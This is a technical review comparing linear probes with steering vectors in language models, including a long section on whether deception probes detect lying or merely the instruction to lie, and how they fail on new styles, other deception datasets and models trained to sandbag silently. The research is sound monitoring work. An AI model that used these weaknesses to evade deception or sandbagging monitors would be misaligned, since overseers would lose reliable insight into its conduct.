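Suppose an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature, and no feature vector is a linear combination of the others. In the example, the sum is s·(1, 0) + n·(1, 1). A probe for s must be orthogonal to (1, 1), because otherwise its score would change with n, so the probe is (1, −1). Raising s without changing n, however, requires adding the vector for s, (1, 0), which isn't orthogonal to (1, 1). So only the probe has to be orthogonal to the other feature vectors.

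Projecting out a nuisance variable can therefore give a steering vector a new side effect. Projecting the formality vector (1, 1) out of the mean difference (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which is the probe's direction. Adding this vector lowers formality by 0.5, while adding the original leaves formality unchanged. Suppose instead that the data were unbalanced and the mean difference contained 0.6 of the formality vector, making it (1.6, 0.6). Balancing the data would restore (1, 0), while projection would again give (0.5, −0.5). In this model, projection is a good control for a probe, but balancing is a better one for a steering vector.

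The argument assumes that later layers recover n correctly. If they computed formality as the inner product with (1, 1), adding (1, 0) would raise the result by 1 and adding (1, −1) would leave it unchanged. More generally, a steering vector should be orthogonal to the directions the model uses to *read* the features one wants to protect. A contrastive dataset doesn't reveal those directions, so a developer has to test for side effects.

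In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered a 3-billion-parameter model to emphasise one of four values, such as social justice, in its answers to climate questions. They used a language model to compare each steered reply with an unsteered one. With ordinary mean-difference vectors, the steered reply was rated as emphasising the intended value more in 55.2% of comparisons, and the other values more in 49.4%. When they made each vector orthogonal to the other three, these figures became 56.8% and 42.9%.

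Since 50% means no change, most of the improvement came from replies that emphasised the other values *less* than an unsteered reply would. The additive model predicts this, because a vector orthogonal to the other features' vectors subtracts some of those features. But the limited length of replies may also contribute, because a reply that says more about one value has less room for the others.

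### Testing a whole family of directions

We can't tell from the two-coordinate example which direction steers a real model better. A small push v changes a behaviour by roughly g·v, where g is the behaviour's sensitivity to each coordinate. Side effects on unrelated text grow roughly as vᵀMv, for some matrix M. Maximising g·v for a fixed side effect has the same form as Fisher's problem, so the best direction is M⁻¹g.

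The best probe, Σ⁻¹d, depends on how activations vary in the data, while the best steering vector, M⁻¹g, depends on how later layers respond to changes in those activations. One reason to expect the mean difference to steer well is that it is the average change those layers receive when the concept changes in real text, but it isn't necessarily close to M⁻¹g.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how far apart the two optima are in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used a family of directions that runs from a probe to the mean difference:

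w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

Here I is the identity matrix. A small λ takes full account of the covariance, and a large λ brings the direction close to d. λ is measured in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the example above, λ = τ gives the direction (1, −0.47), which subtracts about half of the formality and has an AUROC of 0.83. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, more than the number of examples, so the estimated Σ has no inverse and λ must be positive.

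For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. The procedure was:

1. Estimate d and Σ on half of the data.
2. Compute the direction for 13 values of λ, from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, and add the mean difference itself.
3. Measure each direction's AUROC on the other half.
4. Add each direction to the activations at six strengths. For truthfulness, measure how much more likely the true answer becomes relative to the best false one. For sentiment, measure the shift from negative to positive words after "Overall, the experience was".
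5. On 200 unrelated sentences, measure how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes.
6. For a fair comparison, read every direction's steering effect at the same small value of this divergence.

Probes worked best with λ between τ and 3τ, where their AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The directions that steered most strongly had λ between 10τ and 316τ, which puts them much closer to the mean difference. For both concepts in all three models, the best range for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best range for probing. In a sweep over ten layers per model, this held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The exception was an early Llama layer where adding the mean difference didn't make the model more truthful.

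The size of the gap depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect, and no direction was clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them had 27% to 56% more effect. Sadeghi and Becker chose this direction on one part of the held-out data and measured its effect on another, to avoid selecting a direction that did well by chance.

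### What changes with matched texts

In these tests, the researchers still used somewhat different texts for probing and steering. For sentiment, they applied the probe to up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained the first 24 words and the phrase about the experience. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the comparison with the same texts for both. The table gives steering effects relative to that of the mean difference, so 1 means equally strong.

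| Concept and model | Direction at λ = τ, original texts | Direction at λ = τ, matched texts | Chosen best direction, original texts | Chosen best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
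| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In all six cases, the best steering range was still closer to the mean difference than the best probing range was. But the advantage of an intermediate direction for sentiment disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, so much of that advantage had come from the difference in texts. The matched sentiment figures at λ = τ make the gap between the two uses look too large, because the best probes on those texts had a larger λ, up to 32τ in Llama.

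The mean difference isn't a safe choice for steering with every model and prompt. For truthfulness in Gemma with matched texts, the direction at λ = τ steered 1.30 times as strongly as the mean difference, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's own effect to about a third of its original size. The general ordering still held, since directions at 3τ to 10τ steered even better.

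A simple calculation explains much of the pattern. If only the part of a push along d changes the behaviour, a direction's relative effect is its cosine with d multiplied by how much harder one can push along it than along d before reaching the side-effect limit. The directions near the probe end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference and could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. For example, a cosine of 0.3 and a factor of 1.4 would give 0.42 of the mean difference's effect. The calculation correctly located the best steering range in all six cases with the original texts. It underestimated the effects in Gemma and for some sentiment directions, so other parts of the push must sometimes contribute.

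A steering vector can work even if it is a poor probe. Gemma's mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet adding it changed the model's behaviour. A developer who discarded steering vectors with a low AUROC would have rejected it.

### Transferring a probe and a steering vector to another model

Probes and steering vectors also follow different rules when researchers transfer them from one model to another. Suppose a linear map predicts model B's activations from model A's:

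h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Adding v to h_A moves the prediction for h_B by Mv, so a steering vector v becomes Mv. A probe has to give the same score to the same text, which requires a map in the other direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Then

w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

so the probe w becomes Nᵀw. If model B simply recorded every coordinate in units half as large, its numbers would be twice as big. A push would then have to double, while a probe's weights would have to halve.

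Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text for all six ordered pairs of their models. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance AUROC. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. In 11 of 12 comparisons, they kept a smaller share than the probes did. AUROC has a ceiling, which favors the probes, and the count falls to 9 of 12 with a measure that has no ceiling. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

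Probes transferred into Gemma using the rule for steering vectors kept only −10% to 17% of their above-chance AUROC. Probes and steering vectors therefore can't be treated as interchangeable, even if they have the same number of coordinates.

### What a low cosine means

The cosine between a probe and a steering vector depends on the units of the coordinates. Suppose the second coordinate in the example recorded 0.1n instead of n. The discriminant would become (1, −10), because subtracting the same formality would take ten times the weight. Its cosine with the mean difference would fall from 0.71 to 0.10, but the discriminant's AUROC would still be 0.92. We therefore can't infer from a low cosine how much the two directions differ in what they read or change. Park and colleagues propose measuring angles with a different inner product, the causal inner product, to relate the two kinds of vector.

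Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) relied heavily on this cosine in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, but found that it didn't predict whether they could steer a behaviour. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, about both real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

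To compare detection with refusal, they built two directions from the model's output weights, which contain a vector for each token. Adding a token's vector makes that token more likely. The detection direction was the average vector of cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", minus that of confident ones, such as "Paris". The refusal direction was the average vector of words such as "cannot" minus that of words such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. The mean difference between questions about invented things and questions about real ones had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

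But the two word lists overlap. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", while one promotes "It" and the other opposes it. If all token vectors had the same length and were orthogonal to one another, this overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.11. Real token vectors are correlated, so this is only a rough estimate. Still, the word lists could account for much of the 0.12 cosine, and using the same lists for every model could explain why it is stable across models.

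Their comparison case was output format. When asked for data in JSON, the model always wrapped it in the marks that set off a code block. They subtracted the token vector for those marks from the one for an opening brace. The resulting vector distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it removed the marks every time, which none of 100 random directions did.

Detection and steering agree perfectly here because the same vector is used for both. When Galeone and colleagues instead built a format direction from the activations, it was nearly orthogonal to this vector. Independently built directions therefore had cosines near zero both for format, which was easy to steer, and for made-up answers, which were hard to steer. Galeone and colleagues suggest checking whether the vector that steers a behaviour can also detect it. The format vector detected format almost perfectly, while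 the refusal direction separated invented from real things with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

"Failed control" is also too strong a description of their results. Adding the detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. Rotating it 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% on a harder set of invented facts, but that test compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In a pilot with 20 invented things, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates of 80% to 90%, so it is unclear whether the rotation helped.

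### When the data confound detection with behaviour

The mean-difference direction that Galeone and colleagues used detected invented things perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less. A mean difference doesn't cancel noise, so noise cancellation can't explain this result. They think the direction picked up differences in how the prompts were structured.

The model's own behaviour may also have contributed. It made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things and refused about 30%, but did neither for most of the questions about real things. As in the toy model, the mean difference would then contain about 0.7 of whatever represents making up an answer and only 0.3 of whatever represents refusing. Whether a subject is invented is a separate matter from whether the model refuses, just as whether a request is harmful is.

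To find a direction for "unknown", Sadeghi and Becker asked their models 4,000 factual questions and took six answers to each. They then subtracted the mean activation for questions with at least one correct answer from the mean for those with none. The models had declined to answer 68% to 92% of the questions in the second group, and adding the vector made them decline more often. The models and questions differ from those of Galeone and colleagues, but in both cases the vector pushed the model towards what it usually did on the positive examples.

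The same issue affects the cosines that Pan and colleagues report for their four values in an 8-billion-parameter model. The cosines between probes and mean-difference steering vectors were between 0.01 and 0.09, while random pairs averaged 0.012. Pan and colleagues take this to mean that the directions that detect a value are not those that steer it.

However, they trained the probes to tell which questions involved a value, and computed the steering vectors by comparing the same questions with and without a prompt to take on a persona who holds that value. A model can process a question about social justice without preparing to answer as an advocate for it. Because the two methods used different labels and prompts, these cosines can't show how much their directions would differ on the same data.

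The researchers also call the probes causally inert. But in the 3-billion-parameter model, adding a probe's direction raised emphasis on the intended value relative to the others by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for an uncorrected steering vector. The probes steered poorly, as did the steering vectors before the researchers corrected them.

### Echo features

A model might also store the same concept several times. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) explore this possibility in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. They call it a "predict/control discrepancy" when the best vector for predicting a behaviour differs from the best one for changing it ("control" here means steering).

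Their example is a layer that adds information about the previous token to each token's activation:

new activation of token i = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

The matrix A rotates the previous token's vector so that it doesn't get mixed up with the current one. If v represents toxic content in the current token, Av represents toxic content in the previous token. Wattenberg and Viégas call such copies echo features. A method that searches for feature vectors would list v and Av separately, though both represent toxicity.

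Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless word like "the". The token's own toxicity never varies, so the probe can learn only Av. It may predict very well whether the text will turn toxic. But if the next word depends more on the current token's toxicity than on the previous token's, subtracting Av everywhere would have little effect.

To put invented numbers on this, let v and Av be orthogonal vectors of length 1, and let the next word's toxicity respond three times as strongly to v as to Av. Pushes of the same length then have these effects:

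- along Av, an effect of 1
- along v, an effect of 3
- along v + Av, an effect of 4/√2 ≈ 2.8
- along 3v + Av, an effect of √10 ≈ 3.2, the largest possible

Switching to the mean difference wouldn't help here. It is also Av on those last tokens, because v never varies. Only steering experiments can find the right mixture.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe this analysis as speculative. It is plausible because attention copies information between tokens, and they cite a report of many features that seem to represent predicted next tokens. But they acknowledge that ordinary correlations in the data can also make a good probe steer badly. A difference between the best directions for reading and steering is therefore not, by itself, evidence of echo features.

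### Telling the three causes apart

Noise cancellation, confounded data and duplicated features can all make a good probe steer badly, but they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Is the mean difference affected? | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Noise cancellation | No | Steer with the probe's pattern, Σₕw, instead of its weights |
| Confounded data | Yes | Rebuild both directions from the same texts and labels, with the suspected variable balanced |
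| Duplicated features | Yes, depending on the token position | Add each copy separately, at the same side effect |

If the two directions differ because the probe cancels noise, the data are fine, and the developer can keep the probe for reading and use its pattern or the mean difference for steering. If they differ because the data are confounded, the developer needs better controls, not a different formula. If the model stores duplicates of the concept, even a perfectly balanced dataset could give a vector that acts on the wrong copy.

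Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions isolates noise cancellation fairly well, because its members all use the same d and differ only in how much they account for the covariance. Their matched texts show that differences in the data produced much of the advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment. Duplicated features could still have played a part in the truthfulness results. Even with matched texts, Sadeghi and Becker computed the truthfulness directions at the last token of the answer but started steering at the last token of the prompt.

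### Using a probe to decide when to steer

A developer can also use both vectors, with a probe to decide when to steer and a mean difference to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with their "unknown" direction, which should make a model say that it doesn't know instead of giving a wrong answer. They distinguished uncertain errors, which the model repeated in at most two of five further attempts, from confident errors, which it repeated in at least four.

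Without a probe, steering turned many uncertain errors into admissions of ignorance but only 2% to 5% of confident ones. It also made the models withhold some correct answers. The gated version steered only on questions that the probe flagged as probably lacking a correct answer.

| Model | Uncertain errors withheld, no gate | Correct answers withheld, no gate | Uncertain errors withheld, gated | Correct answers withheld, gated | Uncertain errors withheld, weaker steering at the gate's cost |
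|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44.4% | 7.5% | 28.9% | 2.5% | 24.9% |
| Qwen | 30.1% | 3.0% | 25.2% | 0.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemma | 18.3% | 0.8% | 17.4% | 0.6% | 15.0% |

The last column gives the share of uncertain errors that ungated steering withholds when it is weakened enough to lose as few correct answers as gated steering does. Gated steering withheld a larger share in all three models, though the margin was large only in Qwen. Gemma's figures for correct answers come from only five withheld answers without the gate and four with it.

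Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that the gate should keep at least 80% of the benefit on uncertain errors while losing no more than half as many correct answers as without the gate. It met this standard only in Qwen. They also tried a gate that ignores the activations and uses the entropy of the first answer token. That gate met the standard in Llama but not in Qwen or Gemma, so a developer should test this simpler signal before building a probe.

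## Controls for a claim about what the model represents

A developer can judge a monitor by the misbehaviour it catches and a steering vector by the behaviour it changes. A claim that the model represents deception is harder to check because it has two parts. The activations must carry information about deception itself rather than something that accompanies it. The model must also use this information as information about deception when it produces its output.

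A correlate that always accompanies the concept in deployment is ideal for a monitor but undermines a claim about what the model represents. If deployed models deceive when, and only when, an operator tells them to, a monitor can rely on the instruction alone. But a direction that represents deception should also respond correctly in cases that never occur in deployment. It should respond when a model deceives on its own initiative, and not when a model ignores the instruction and tells the truth. The more reliable the correlate, the fewer natural examples separate it from deception, so researchers have to construct them.

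### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three conditions for representation that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and turns each into a test for language models.

The first is *information*. Let Z be the label and h the activation. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

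where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss is never below H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees that the information is there. If half the examples are deceptive, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about the label.

Carrying information about something is a weak requirement for representing it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that smoke carries information about fire. If the instruction and the deception coincide in the data, the same probe carries 0.9 bits of information about each.

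The second condition is *use*, which Harding tests with an ablation. The ablation must make every plausible probe for the property less certain, since later layers may read the property differently from the probe that found it. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information.

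Ablating a concept is evidence that the model uses it only if the output changes in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, that is evidence that the model uses this information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the ablation has damaged something else. Similarly, ablating deception in a model that has been ordered to lie about the capital of France should make "Paris" more likely, and gibberish would not be evidence of use.

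The third condition is *misrepresentation*. It must be possible for the activations to represent the property incorrectly, and correcting them should improve the output. Suppose a model classifies a user's joke as a lie and issues a warning. If a direction represents deception, moving the activation towards "honest" should remove the warning. It is less clear what would count as an error when the deception is the model's own, because the model would have to be mistaken about its own intention.

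*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also prefers a general account of representation to Harding's, which defines representation relative to a task. Defining it that way seems harmless for a concept direction, provided that the claim names the task.

Harding thinks the properties to control for depend on which explanations one wants to evaluate. She recommends a generous list, since probes take little compute and controlling for redundant properties does no harm. This is good advice for properties like topic or length, but not for features that are part of the concept itself. If an ablation of deception had to leave every probe for the intention to mislead working, it would remove little. Harding allows that when two properties are so closely correlated that nobody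 can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which one the model represents.

### Requirements for a belief-like representation

A liar believes that what they are saying is false, so a model that represents its own lies as lies must also represent truth in some belief-like way. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

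- **Accuracy.** The decoded beliefs should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Researchers can only use settled facts for this, and on settled facts, being true coincides with being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", to a dataset that had none. The accuracy of existing probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.
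- **Coherence.** Rewording a sentence shouldn't change the decoded belief, and negating it should reverse it. This is not enough by itself, because "most Westerners believe this" can behave in much the same way.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. This requirement is partly practical. A model could track truth in a piecemeal way and have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.
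- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it decides what to output. This is harder to test for belief than for grammar, because true beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar, who then say different things.

These requirements carry over to deception with some adjustment, and each excludes a different rival explanation.

| Requirement | Rival explanation | Test for a deception direction |
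|---|---|---|
| Information, or accuracy | It tracks an instruction, a tone or certain words | Compare lies with honest replies that share these |
| Coherence | It tracks the wording | Reword a lie, which shouldn't change the score, then put the same sentence in a quiz as an option to reject, which should lower it |
| Uniformity | It tracks a peculiarity of one dataset | Apply it to other kinds of deception without retraining |
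| Use | The information is there but the model ignores it | Ablate it and see whether the model deceives less while its other abilities remain |
| Misrepresentation | It changes the output by some unrelated route | Correct it where the model takes an honest remark for a lie |

### Near-perfect probes on four models

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar ran several tests of this kind on four open models from the Gemma 3 family, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For the main dataset, each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. Unlike in the running example, the models wrote their own replies. A logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the reply had an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model.

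A text classifier that used only word frequencies scored at most about 0.56, so the probes weren't just counting words in the replies. But the probes' AUROC already exceeded 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers. That is very early for a model to have worked out a deception, which suggests that a trace of the instruction is enough to separate the two sets. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers from the search for the best probe for this reason, but later layers can carry the same trace.

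Other work gives more direct evidence that probes rely on text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* describes probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) that had an AUROC of 0.89 on ordinary transcripts, but only 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it. For biased behaviour, the figures were 0.74 and 0.58. *False Sense of Security* (2025) also reports that probes for harmful requests depend on surface patterns and trigger words.

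In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. Chance is 0.5, so the probes still separated malicious from harmless texts, but usually scored the harmless ones higher. Removing the words may have altered the two kinds of text in different ways.

### When the model was told to lie and didn't

The most informative comparison in Kumar's study uses cases where the models were told to lie but didn't. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model still gave the correct answer. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model named the pituitary as the master gland of the endocrine system under both instructions.

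The probe separated these correct answers from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.999 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.998 for the 27-billion-parameter model. For replies in which the model lied, the figures were 0.998 and 1.000. A probe that detected false answers should have separated the correct answers from honest replies no better than chance.

The method for sorting the replies was crude, since it only checked whether the expected answer appeared in the text. One reply that dated a musical's setting to "World War II" counted as a lie because it didn't contain "WWII". But such errors can't explain the result. Suppose the probe detected only falsity, and a share m of the supposedly correct answers were really lies. The AUROC for that group would be

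m + (1 − m)/2

To reach 0.998, m would have to be 0.996, so nearly every "correct" answer would have to be false.

Three hypotheses about what the direction tracks predict different scores:

| The direction tracks | Told to lie, and lies | Told to lie, but answers correctly | Told to be honest, but misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | High | High | Low |
| False answers | High | Low | High if the answer is false |
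| Intention to mislead | High | High only if the model was trying to mislead | High |
| Result | High | High | No data |

The result rules out the second hypothesis but not the other two. Examples for the last column would separate the instruction from the intention. The existing correct answers might do so too, if someone could sort them into failed attempts to mislead and cases in which the model ignored the instruction. Kumar thinks the similar AUROCs favour the prompt as the explanation, but doesn't rule out intention.

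Kumar also concludes that the probe cannot distinguish successful from failed deception, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. Both AUROCs compare replies under the deceptive instruction with honest replies, and both are close to the maximum. If honest replies scored 0, failed lies 5 and successful lies 10, both AUROCs would be 1 even though the probe separated the two kinds of lie perfectly. Testing the conclusion would require comparing the scores of successful and failed lies directly, which Kumar does not do.

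The probe does respond to the deceptive-prompt condition when no lie follows, and this has different consequences for the three uses:

- As a monitor, it suits an operator who worries about deceptive instructions. If it flagged every reply under such instructions, though, 29% to 41% of those alarms would concern correct answers. These data give no estimate of how often it would catch a model that deceives without instructions.
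- As a steering vector, it might reproduce the effect of the instruction, which led to a false answer only 59% to 71% of the time. Subtracting it might make a model less responsive to orders to lie without affecting unprompted deception. Kumar didn't test steering.
- As evidence for a representation claim, it leaves the most obvious rival explanation standing.

### New styles and other kinds of deception

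Kumar next asked the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, and applied the original probes. The mean AUROC fell to 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485, from the smallest model to the largest. The probes may have done worse on the larger models because those models follow style instructions more faithfully.

Every test prompt still began with either "Answer honestly" or "Deliberately give a false answer", so probes that only detected the instruction should have kept working. The probes must therefore have depended partly on how the instruction affects a plainly written reply, or perhaps on the exact wording of the original prompts.

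In a second experiment, adding examples in four of the styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC on the other four to 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the 27-billion-parameter model. But in the larger model, the probe trained without the added styles already had a mean AUROC of 0.921 on the same four styles, compared with 0.485 in the first experiment. The known difference is that it read layer 34 instead of layer 27. Varied training data therefore account for only about 0.06 of the total increase of 0.50, contrary to Kumar's inference that the collapse was entirely due to narrow training data.

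If a probe works in styles it wasn't trained on, tone is less likely to explain its results. The instruction could still explain them, because the same two instructions accompany every style.

A more demanding test applies a probe to a different kind of deception. Kumar used two more datasets, one of deceptive role-play and one in which the model's answer contradicts its estimated belief. The table gives each probe's AUROC on the datasets it wasn't trained on, by model size in billions of parameters.

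| Trained on | Tested on | 1 | 4 | 12 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| False answers | Contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | False answers | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | False answers | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
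| Contradicted beliefs | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Each of these probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on its own dataset. But in the largest model, the probe for false answers ranked 85% of pairs from the belief dataset in the wrong order, so whatever it tracks is negatively correlated with that dataset's labels.

Kumar checked whether the probes failed because they read the wrong layer for the new dataset. Retraining them at that dataset's best layer didn't help on average. The numbers in this check need correction, though, because it lists average transfer AUROCs before retraining of 0.711 and 0.602 for the two largest models, while the table above gives 0.575 and 0.418.

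Poor transfer is strong evidence that none of these probes has found a general direction for deception, but weaker evidence that no such direction exists. Training selects the direction that best separates deceptive from honest examples in one dataset, and that direction could reflect a peculiarity of the dataset even if the model also has a signal common to all three. Poor transfer also fits Natarajan and colleagues' finding that probes matched to a type of deception perform better.

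### Does the study rule out a single direction?

Kumar says the study "decisively" rejects the hypothesis that a single direction encodes deception. The argument rests partly on a test of probes given only the activations' top principal component, the axis of greatest variation. These probes had AUROCs between 0.609 and 0.804, while probes given five components all exceeded 0.90.

But the full linear probe, which had an AUROC of at least 0.998, is itself a single direction, because it scores an activation by w·h. The five-component probe is also a single direction, because a weighted sum of five inner products with h is itself an inner product with h.

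Failing the one-component test shows only that deception isn't the largest source of variation. Suppose activations have two coordinates, one for topic with a variance of 9 and one for deception that is +1 or −1. The top principal component is topic, which has an AUROC of 0.5 for deception, so deception fails the test even though the second coordinate separates the classes perfectly.

Kumar also examined the differences between paired deceptive and honest activations. The test compares their variance along each principal component with the variance after randomly reversing the signs of the differences, and no component exceeded the random versions. The test was very unlikely to show one, because a difference vector x and its reverse −x both contribute xxᵀ to the spread around zero, so reversing signs leaves this spread unchanged. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first.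 In the real data, this removes the consistent difference between deception and honesty, whereas in the randomised data the mean is already close to zero. A stronger deception signal would therefore make the real variance smaller relative to the randomised variance. The reported ratios for the first component, between 0.798 and 1.000, are consistent with this.

### Entropy as a confound or an effect

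A deception probe might actually measure next-token entropy, which is how unsure the model is of the next token. Whether to control for entropy depends on why it goes along with deception. If an unusual prompt makes the model less sure of its wording whether or not it deceives, entropy is a confound, and removing it makes the claim that the probe's direction represents deception more convincing. But if inventing a falsehood makes the model unsure, entropy is an effect of deception, and controlling for it could be overcontrol that removes part of the signal.

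Suppose that removing entropy lowered a deception probe's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.70. The probe could have mostly measured entropy, or the control could have removed much of what deception does to the model. Researchers would need more evidence to tell which, such as results on honest tasks that are just as hard to word as lies.

Kumar's results avoid the dilemma because removing the variation associated with entropy from the activations never changed the AUROC by more than 0.004, in tests on three datasets in each of four models. The correlation between entropy and the probe's score was at most 0.454 in size, and its sign differed from case to case. Whichever causal explanation is true, these probes aren't just measuring this entropy.

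The test's entropy measure has a weakness. It converts activations at an intermediate layer directly into next-token probabilities, using weights that the model normally applies after its last layer. In 8 of the 12 cases the resulting entropy was between about 10.7 and 11.9, equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over more than a thousand tokens. In those cases it is probably a poor measure of the model's real uncertainty. The largest model's answers to factual questions are a better case, with entropies of 0.21 for honest replies and 0.09 for deceptive ones. Removing entropy lowered the AUROC there by only 0.0006. But any control may have little effect on an AUROC this close to 1 if the activations contain several signals that each separate the data.

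### Detecting, steering and silencing

None of these tests shows that the model uses the information the probe detects. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a LessWrong forum post that has not been peer reviewed, describes a small experiment on this question. The experiment tested whether directions for refusal and sycophancy could be used to detect each behaviour, steer it and *silence* it. Silencing means ablating the direction and checking whether the behaviour becomes rarer.

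The author reports that every direction could steer its behaviour, with larger effects at greater strengths, but that many failed to silence it:

| Model and behaviour | Does ablating the mean difference silence it? | Does ablating the logistic regression direction silence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2, refusal | No, refusals rose by 3 percentage points | Yes |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Yes | No effect |
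| Mistral 7B, refusal | No | Not at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The post also says that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but its table gives 0.49 for the mean difference in Mistral, so the summary can't be right.

The toy model shows how a direction can steer well and still fail to silence. Let d = v_c + k·v_z, where the concept vector v_c and the nuisance vector v_z are orthogonal and have length 1. Adding d adds all of v_c, so steering works. But ablating d from an activation that contains v_c and no v_z leaves a share of the concept equal to

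k² / (1 + k²)

With k = 3, 90% of the concept remains. The ablation has mostly removed the nuisance.

To fix this, the author removes the largest source of variation within the classes before computing the mean difference. In Gemma 2, ablating the new direction lowered refusals by 17 percentage points. The post proposes choosing between the old and new directions by their cosine, and reports that this rule found a direction that suppressed the behaviour in 17 of 22 cases and gave a warning in the other five. But the author fitted the rule's threshold to those same cases and is unsure whether it applies to other behaviours.

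The post's claim that only silencing proves a direction is a causal handle on the behaviour is too strong. If ablation fails to silence a behaviour, the model may still use the concept, because the direction may be impure or later layers may restore what the ablation removed. If ablation succeeds, the direction may represent something else that the behaviour depends on. For example, a model that could no longer recognise harmful requests would refuse less, but the ablated direction would represent harmfulness rather than refusal. Harding therefore requires an ablation to leave other properties unchanged, but the post reports only changes in how often the behaviour occurs.

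An ablation also needs a baseline. Ablating a random direction is often too weak a baseline because it changes the activation very little. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction typically accounts for about 1/64 of an activation's length. Harding suggests a fairer baseline of random changes that move the activation as far as the ablation does.

### Baselines from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the data with methods that were standard at the time. The analysis didn't correct for testing many spots in the brain at once, so it found some whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on language models has the same kind of problem. In its example, a probe on BERT, an early language model, partly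 predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative, even though the model's weights were random.

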